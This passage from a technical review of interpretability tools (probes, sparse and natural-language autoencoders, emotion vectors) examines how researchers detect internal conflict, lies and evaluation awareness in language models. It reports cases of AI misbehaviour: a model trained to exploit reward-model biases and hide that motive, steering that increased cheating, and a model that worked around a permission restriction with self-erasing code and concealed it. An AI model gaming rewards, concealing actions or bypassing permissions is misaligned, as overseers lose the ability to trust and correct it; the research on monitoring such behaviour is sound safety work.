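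An answer can also be wrong because the model is biased towards one option. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* separates this bias from hidden knowledge by adding a third reading, the margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored 50% always answered "yes" because its margin was always positive. But the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

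Most of the disagreement in the smallest model came from a badly placed threshold. If the probe had been accurate and the margin at chance, the model would have computed the verdict but the verdict would not have reached the output, which is much closer to what a conflict detector should find. On a maze task that was too hard for the model, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54, so there was little knowledge for the output to leave out.

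Comparing a probe with the model's answer is also misleading if the probe has learned patterns specific to one dataset. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table compares the first probe with Qwen2.5-7B's answers.

| Questions | Model correct | Probe correct | Same option |
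|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| Maths word problems | 47.8% | 50.3% | 60.3% |

The large gap on common misconceptions could reflect knowledge that the model fails to use. But the probe trained on labelled questions of the same kind, so it may have learned that popular-sounding answers tend to be wrong. The same doubt applies to a test of social bias in which "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe can learn from the labels that "undetermined" is often right, even if the model doesn't represent which questions it is right for.

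On the maths problems, a disagreement between the probe and the model was weak evidence that the probe was right. They chose different options on 39.7% of the questions, but the probe was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate. The probe disagreed with the model and was right on at most 21.1% of all questions, so it was wrong in at least 47% of the disagreements.

Even a correct internal reading may not predict the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one that reasoned at length before answering. A probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but was close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence did not predict this either,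 because they mostly gave one of two extreme values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable.

### When a faulty reading looks like a conflict

Comparing two readings gives a result whose meaning people can check. For example, an alarm can show that a request scored as harmless but that the model is about to refuse it, while a high Gini index or Mahalanobis distance gives no such explanation. The disadvantage is that an error in either reading looks the same as a conflict.

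Suppose two yes-no readings are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. When the model has no conflict, the readings still disagree in 18% of cases. If 50 of 1,000 cases involve a real conflict, treating disagreement as conflict would flag 41 of them, along with 171 of the 950 cases without one. Replacing a labelled probe with Contrast-Consistent Search would reduce the need for labels, but the new reading might not measure the model's belief at all.

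Real errors can be much larger. Jayabahu compared probes for the same secret bit across 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted separately for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe fitted on another version of the prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. A conflict score based on the gap between the two probes would have been high for some prompts, although both were supposed to measure the same bit.

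A useful baseline is the disagreement between two probes for the same property, trained on different examples or wordings. If a deontology probe disagrees with a utilitarian probe no more than with a second deontology probe, the disagreement isn't evidence of a conflict between the theories. This baseline could be high for the probes that Xu and colleagues trained, since a paraphrase often changed their predictions.

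## Feature dictionaries, written explanations and the case of answer thrashing

Comparing two internal readings only works if researchers already know what to compare, and they often don't when a model behaves strangely during training. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders can help because they produce readable output without requiring anyone to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic has used such tools to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer and kept writing another. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own large models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

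### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, and the autoencoder calculates how active it is. In the basic version, it computes the list of feature activities $f$ from the activation $h$, then rebuilds the activation from $f$:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, each with length 1. Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise the average of

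$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. The activities add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the loss is lower with one. Training therefore tends to create a separate feature for any combination that occurs often.

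The objective used to train a feature dictionary doesn't refer to conflict. Two incompatible answers may appear as two active features, but someone has to notice that they are incompatible. A rare state may not get a feature, because a feature that is seldom active does little to reduce the average loss. This is a form of the salience problem that affects Contrast-Consistent Search.

Training also leaves the features unnamed. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and calculate which words its direction makes more likely. A person or another model then writes a label that seems to fit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of sparse autoencoders must be interpreted.

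A label based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the rest. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post on the history of the field, describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could also be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams also produced different dictionaries for the same model, and using dictionaries to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

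Researchers usually build dictionaries because single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this for modern models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Other researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. If he is right, researchers could read many concepts directly from neurons, but they would still have to work out what each neuron does.

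### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. If the prediction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

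Training minimises the average squared error between the activation $h$ and the version $\text{AR}(z)$ that the reconstructor builds from the description $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

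Without preparation, a verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network as input. The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. An additional penalty helped keep the text readable.

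Like a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no labels for what the activations contain. But the verbaliser learns its style from one model's guesses about what another model might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions also miss 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations, so they could entirely miss a conflict that shifts an activation slightly in one direction out of thousands.

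### Testing whether the descriptions are true

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. The two models could develop a private code that carries information in sentence order or odd word choices. In early runs without the summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

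They also tested the NLAs in five settings where they knew something that the activation should contain. For three Claude models, the scores improved as the FVE rose, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests show that the descriptions contain real information, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden, because a model that just read the original text would probably do well on all five.

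Many individual claims in NLA descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

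All of these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, which isn't possible for a claim that the model is torn between two answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one, and it almost always replied with an even number. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was considering both kinds of reply and had not yet committed to either.

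They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave more odd numbers than with a random vector of the same kind. This is better evidence than they got from a similar experiment, where they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", because this time they didn't mention odd numbers in the edit. But the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

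Researchers can also test a reading without knowing the true state by changing something that should affect that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the model as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. This rule requires a very strict grader, because one that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions would flag about 40% of ordinary replies if its errors were independent. The measure flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

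The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where no reply mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. These results support using the NLA to compare conditions, but they don't show that its absolute numbers are meaningful. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the replies stated, probably because few of the 50 random tokens came from the relevant passage.

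### Two answers to a sum

In one of the NLA case studies, a tool's output conflicted with a model's calculation. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The graph included an "ends in 91" feature from the original question and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the "ends in 91" feature had more influence.

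This is close to what a conflict detector should find, which is two incompatible answers and how the model arrived at one of them. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A monitor that searched the descriptions for "deception" would have flagged a correct answer.

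An explanation that doesn't mention a conflict is even harder to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its replies, and to hide this. Investigating agents with access to an NLA could find the hidden motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, as they revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general motive. However, the NLA result depended on the layer. The successful NLA was applied to a layer just before the middle of the network, while explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through included specific biases but never the scoring system.

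The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the background facts of the hidden motive. Some of the information in its explanations may have come from those weights and not from the activation it was given. That information would still help an investigator, but it wouldn't show what the model represented at that token.

The method generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Longer transcripts have to be sampled, and a short-lived conflict could easily fall between the samples.

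### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers researchers know from the original prompt. This makes the method supervised, although its output looks much like an NLA's. Researchers can ask an oracle directly about a conflict, but its training examples rarely involve anything similar, so researchers have to trust that it generalises.

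The question can mislead the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA also makes things up, but it doesn't receive a question that hints at the expected answer.

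The two kinds of tool gave noticeably different results on the blackmail test. Anthropic often found evaluation awareness with an oracle and 50 random tokens per transcript, even in transcripts where it was never mentioned. With the NLA and the same number of tokens, Anthropic found less awareness than was openly stated in the transcripts. We can't tell which tool was more accurate because the true level is unknown.

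### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes alternated between two answers, and named this "answer thrashing". In the published example, a geometry problem about the area of a triangle, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but first wrote that S was 48. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, confirmed it, and gave its final answer as 48 cm².

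The model repeatedly identified the mistake but failed to correct it. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", apologised, gave 48 again, switched to capital letters, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. At the end it repeated the calculation correctly, stated that S was 24, and on the next line gave the area as 48.

Training had rewarded the answer 48 because the problem's label was wrong. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, and thinks the memorised answer conflicted with the model's correct reasoning.

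Answer thrashing is an unusually useful case because people can establish both sides of the conflict without looking at the activations. The training data contain the wrong label, and anyone can check the arithmetic. In most studies of conflict, researchers have to infer at least one side from how the model answers in another situation.

Anthropic used two methods to look for the memorised answer inside the model. An attribution graph traced the "48" in the reply to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem statement, produced text about recognising a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

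The feature was active during the problem statement, before the model had written any calculation, so memorisation is a much better explanation. A correct silent calculation at that point would have produced 24. If the feature had become active only after the model wrote 48, it could have been just a record of the mistake.

The oracle's output is weaker evidence. If the oracle began as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, it may also have memorised 48 and recognised the problem for itself. Its output would then confirm that training had stored the wrong answer, but not that the activation contained it. The attribution graph doesn't have this weakness, though it only estimates the feature's influence. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then wrote 24.

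These findings concern the memorised side of the conflict. The model's written reasoning, which was clear enough in this example, is the evidence that it also had the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later applied NLAs, a label-free method, to the same failure. By then the conflict was already apparent from the model's own complaints, and Anthropic had proposed memorised labels as the cause, so NLAs didn't discover it.

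### Panic without a conflict

Anthropic also looked for sparse-autoencoder features related to emotion. A feature it labelled as panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing. It was also active in many other long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement-learning episodes, an estimate that excludes spurious activations.

The feature may have detected distress that the model didn't write down. Or it may respond to something common in long reasoning, such as a problem that is going badly, in which case the label is too dramatic. The feature's activity can't distinguish these explanations, because its label comes from the passages on which it was most active.

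A frustration feature shows more clearly that such features can be active without a conflict. It was active in some cases of thrashing, but also when the model tried to evaluate an integral and every approach led back to the equation I = I. The model was stuck, but it had no second answer competing with the first. Another feature, related to apologising for typing errors, was active in many thrashing transcripts, but it adds little because a reader could already see the apologies in the text.

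Anthropic included these results in its assessment of the model's welfare. In interviews about answer thrashing, Claude Opus 4.6 called the phenomenon a plausible candidate for bad experience, on the grounds that something was overriding its own calculation. Some of the interviewed instances had first read a draft of the system card or the document describing Claude's intended character. The comment is a reasonable argument about what would matter if the model had experiences, but it isn't a measurement of an experience.

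### How researchers make an emotion vector

Anthropic tracked emotions in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with directions it had built for that purpose. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 1,200 stories per emotion.

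They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, skipping the first 49 tokens of every story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. The emotion vector is the difference between one emotion's average $\mu_e$ and the average over all of them:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{k=1}^{171} \mu_k$$

Emotion vectors are supervised, because they come from the difference-of-means method applied to 171 categories. But each story is labeled with the emotion in it, not with whether the model has a conflict. Using the vectors to detect conflict therefore requires assuming that conflict goes with certain emotions.

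Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues found the main directions $u_j$ in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them:

$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_j (u_j \cdot v_e)\, u_j$$

If a vector were (3, 4) and neutral text varied mainly along (1, 0), removing the component along that direction would leave (0, 4). The paper acknowledges that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

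The vectors respond to context as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) reproduced several of the findings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, including the correlation between emotion vectors and preferences.

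An emotion vector tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, including the emotions of users and fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting state with a logistic-regression probe trained on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or had no occasion to express it. With 15 emotions to choose from, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

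### Answer thrashing in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6's. The newer model usually recovered and produced the right output, but it sometimes gave up and returned something like an empty list.

These figures imply that answer thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of them, so even if it was active in every case of thrashing, more than nine in ten of the episodes where it was active would have contained no thrashing.

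Answer thrashing can also happen without wrong labels. Claude Mythos Preview thrashed over variable names in code, repeatedly trying to write one name and producing another. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not just memorised answers. In these cases, the conflict is between the word the model is trying to write and the word that habit makes most likely, rather than between two answers to a question.

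Anthropic averaged the emotion vectors' activity over 40 examples. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first produced the wrong word, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

The pattern is consistent, but the emotion vectors reacted to the mistake, not to the conflict that led to it. In the triangle problem, the "say 48" feature was active while Claude Opus 4.6 was still reading the question. If the same is true of Claude Mythos Preview, the conflict exists well before the emotion vectors react, which happens only after the wrong word is in the text. An average of 40 examples also doesn't show how well the vectors would identify a single case.

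The same system card includes a useful comparison case, although Anthropic doesn't present it as one. Claude Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output, and it made 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first dozen or so attempts, "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, and "sorry" rose towards the end as it redrafted its apology. Repeated failure was enough to activate negative emotion vectors without a memorised answer competing with a correct one.

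### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and depend on the model's internal concept of that emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all, and proposes that the model instead represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly capture these features.

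On this view, the "desperate" vector activates because an agent is running out of options. The vector would be useful when the situation and the emotion occur together, but it wouldn't capture any part of the situation that has no corresponding emotion.

Peiris's main example is another episode from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in which the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts, fell when the model settled for a trivial case with the variables set to zero, and rose again when the model briefly doubted this approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong proof is hard to explain as an emotion, but easy if the vectors track the situation of finishing a task.

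That argument isn't convincing, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The steering results are a bigger problem for the emotional interpretation. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more on tasks, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering against the "calm" vector also made it cheat more, but its text became agitated. If the vectors controlled emotions in the ordinary sense, we would expect behaviour and tone to go together more reliably.

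The preference data in the system card also fit Peiris's view. Across four Claude models, task preference correlated with arousal (the intensity of an emotion) at 0.35 to 0.43, and with valence (how positive an emotion is) at −0.14 to 0.22. In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the vectors most strongly associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic interprets this as heightened engagement, which is closer to a description of the situation than to rage.

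Even the Tylenol result is ambiguous, because both theories predict the "terrified" response. The user said they felt great, and Sofroniew and colleagues explain the response as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the speaker's emotion.

Peiris proposes to settle the question with episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview concealed something it had done. In one, it worked around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes uses sparse-autoencoder features, such as ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, and written explanations of activations, but not emotion vectors. Peiris suggests three comparisons:

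- Apply the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors miss what matters for safety.
- Calculate the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For a feature representing unsafe code, the similarity to the nearest emotion vectors was only about 0.13.
- Apply the sparse autoencoder to the episodes of repeated failure. If features related to cheating become active before "desperate" rises, desperation is probably not what causes the cheating.

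The first comparison would show whether monitoring emotions is enough to catch concealment, which is the more practical question. It wouldn't fully decide between the two theories, because a model could have functional emotions in some situations and conceal things without any emotion in others, as people sometimes do.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a later philosophical paper, takes a position between the two. It accepts that the representations affect behaviour but describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

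For detecting conflict, it does not matter much whether the vectors track emotions or situations. They respond to frustration in the first case and to repeated failure in the second, with or without a conflict. A direct test would compare thrashing with equally long struggles in which the model had only one candidate answer. If "stubborn" and "outraged" were just as active in those struggles, they would be signs of failure rather than conflict.

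### How much Anthropic relies on these tools

Answer thrashing was noticed because the model wrote about it at length. Future models may write about such conflicts less often. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model resolved a conflict without writing about it, someone reading the transcript would see no sign of it.

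Lindsey gives this as one reason for a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which he announced on 3 December 2026. The team used to focus on breaking networks into components and explaining how those components interact. It now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

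According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

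## Testing a label-free metric against labelled data

Researchers want label-free metrics for conflicts that nobody can label, but they need labels to find out whether a metric works. They can get those labels by creating other conflicts on purpose. They can check that the metric detects these conflicts, then try it on another kind of created conflict that wasn't used to develop it. If the metric still works, there is some reason to trust it on conflicts that nobody created.

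The final test counts only if the experimenter has already fixed the layer, the token, the threshold and which end of the scale means "conflict". Many published results for label-free methods, including those for CCS, don't meet this condition.

### Conflicts made on purpose

Researchers can create conflicts with quirky models, but it is simpler to instruct a model to lie, so that its statement contradicts what it represents as true. Much of the evidence on transfer therefore concerns lies.

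Labels based on whether the model was told to lie can be wrong. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in one dataset may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. Such errors can make a lie detector score lower than a detector that only recognises the instruction to lie. If 35% of the examples labelled as lies are really honest answers, a perfect lie detector can't distinguish them from the other honest answers, so its AUROC is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825. A perfect detector of the instruction gets 1.0.

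A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. When other prompts had Gemini play characters such as a secret service agent, it almost always stopped roleplaying after a single request. They think the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen involves no conflict, although the experimenter would have labelled it a lie.

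### Residual rank as a worked example

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested a label-free conflict score on small models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The score starts from a table of the activations at one layer, with one row for each token. The table's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is the share that remains after the eight largest:

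$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

If the singular values add up to 100 and the eight largest add up to 90, the residual rank is 0.10. Nyoma averages this value over the layers. The score is meant to rise when a model represents the truth internally but outputs a falsehood, because its activations would then contain more competing structure.

Most lies are also wrong answers, so Nyoma trained two kinds of GPT-2 model to separate conflict from error. The first kind answered correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and then gave a wrong answer. The second kind learned only the wrong answers, so it should have had no correct answer to contradict. In the smaller GPT-2, scores averaged 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the second kind of model, and 0.076 for honest answers.

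This comparison rules out wrongness as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the trigger, which appeared only in the prompts for lies and made them longer. A table can't have more nonzero singular values than rows, so a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero, and extra tokens tend to raise the score. The honest answers and the wrong answers from the second model followed the same prompts and had almost the same scores, as we would expect if the score depended mainly on the prompt. Adding the trigger to the second model's prompts would have been a better control.

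Nyoma did control for length in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts. Lies still scored higher for all 20 facts, although the ratio of the average scores fell from 1.49 to 1.33. Repeating a token adds rows to the table but little variety, so this control is weaker than it looks.

A bluffing game provides better evidence. The prompt told the model to make the user believe something false, and a comparison prompt of similar length told it to help a teammate. The lies scored higher for all 24 facts in Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 in Phi-3-mini. But the score may still reflect the instruction to mislead rather than a conflict. Comparing honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their hinted questions, would remove this doubt.

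The score also partly tracks uncertainty, at least in the smallest chat model. There, invented answers to questions the model couldn't answer averaged 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. In the two larger chat models, lies scored clearly higher than invented answers.

### Transfer to an unseen kind of conflict

Even probes trained on labelled data often fail when the kind of conflict changes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on honest answers and instructed lies about simple statements, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With the most data and access to the most layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies but 0.67 on other kinds of lie.

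The worst results came from questions where the user states a harmful purpose and the model chooses an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. The AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Inaccurate labels may be part of the reason. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was deliberately unhelpful, so these responses barely count as lies.

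Beyond about 560 training examples, the probes kept improving on instructed lies, but their AUROC on the other kinds fell slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples taught the probes details specific to instructed lies.

The way the conflict is created also affects the results. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with deception that the model chose when the scenario only gave it a reason to deceive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified the instructed cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on the spontaneous cases. When the probes also had to classify whether the model had invented or omitted something, those trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the spontaneous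 omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed lies do, so a probe that can find the subtle traces also finds the obvious ones. If so, instructed lies are the easier test, and passing only that test is weak evidence that a metric works. The study covers one model, and another model labelled the examples of spontaneous deception.

Two kinds of conflict may have something in common even when a method that detects one fails on the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, one for each of five kinds of true and false statements, including facts, logic and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the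 kinds together worked on all of them, so the activations contained a common signal that the narrower probes didn't detect.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the similarity of two probes' weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, once they took into account how the test activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

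Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which weights all directions equally, including thousands in which the activations barely vary. But computing it requires a probe for the new kind of lie, and therefore labels, so we can't use it to predict how well a metric will do on conflicts that nobody can label.

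### Labelled and label-free probes on the same judgements

If labelled probes learn details specific to their training examples, a label-free method might transfer better. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, using judgements about which of two texts is better. They used open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three datasets cover the quality of news summaries and stories, and three cover common sense, such as choosing the ending that fits a story.

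In each contrast pair, one prompt ended by stating that the better text was "Choice 1" and the other that it was "Choice 2". The label-free probe was the top principal component of the differences between the pairs' normalised activations. The supervised probe was a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model directly which text was better, with the texts in both orders, and averaged its probabilities to cancel any preference for a position.

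The label-free probes agreed with the human labels better than this calibrated prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. The supervised probes did better still. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, both kinds of probe had an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

The ranking reversed when the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the five other datasets used for training.

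| Test dataset | Supervised | Label-free |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NEWSROOM) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Stories (HANNA) | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Story endings (ROCStories) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Questions about a passage (MCTACO) | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Order of events (CaTeRS) | 0.71 | 0.78 |

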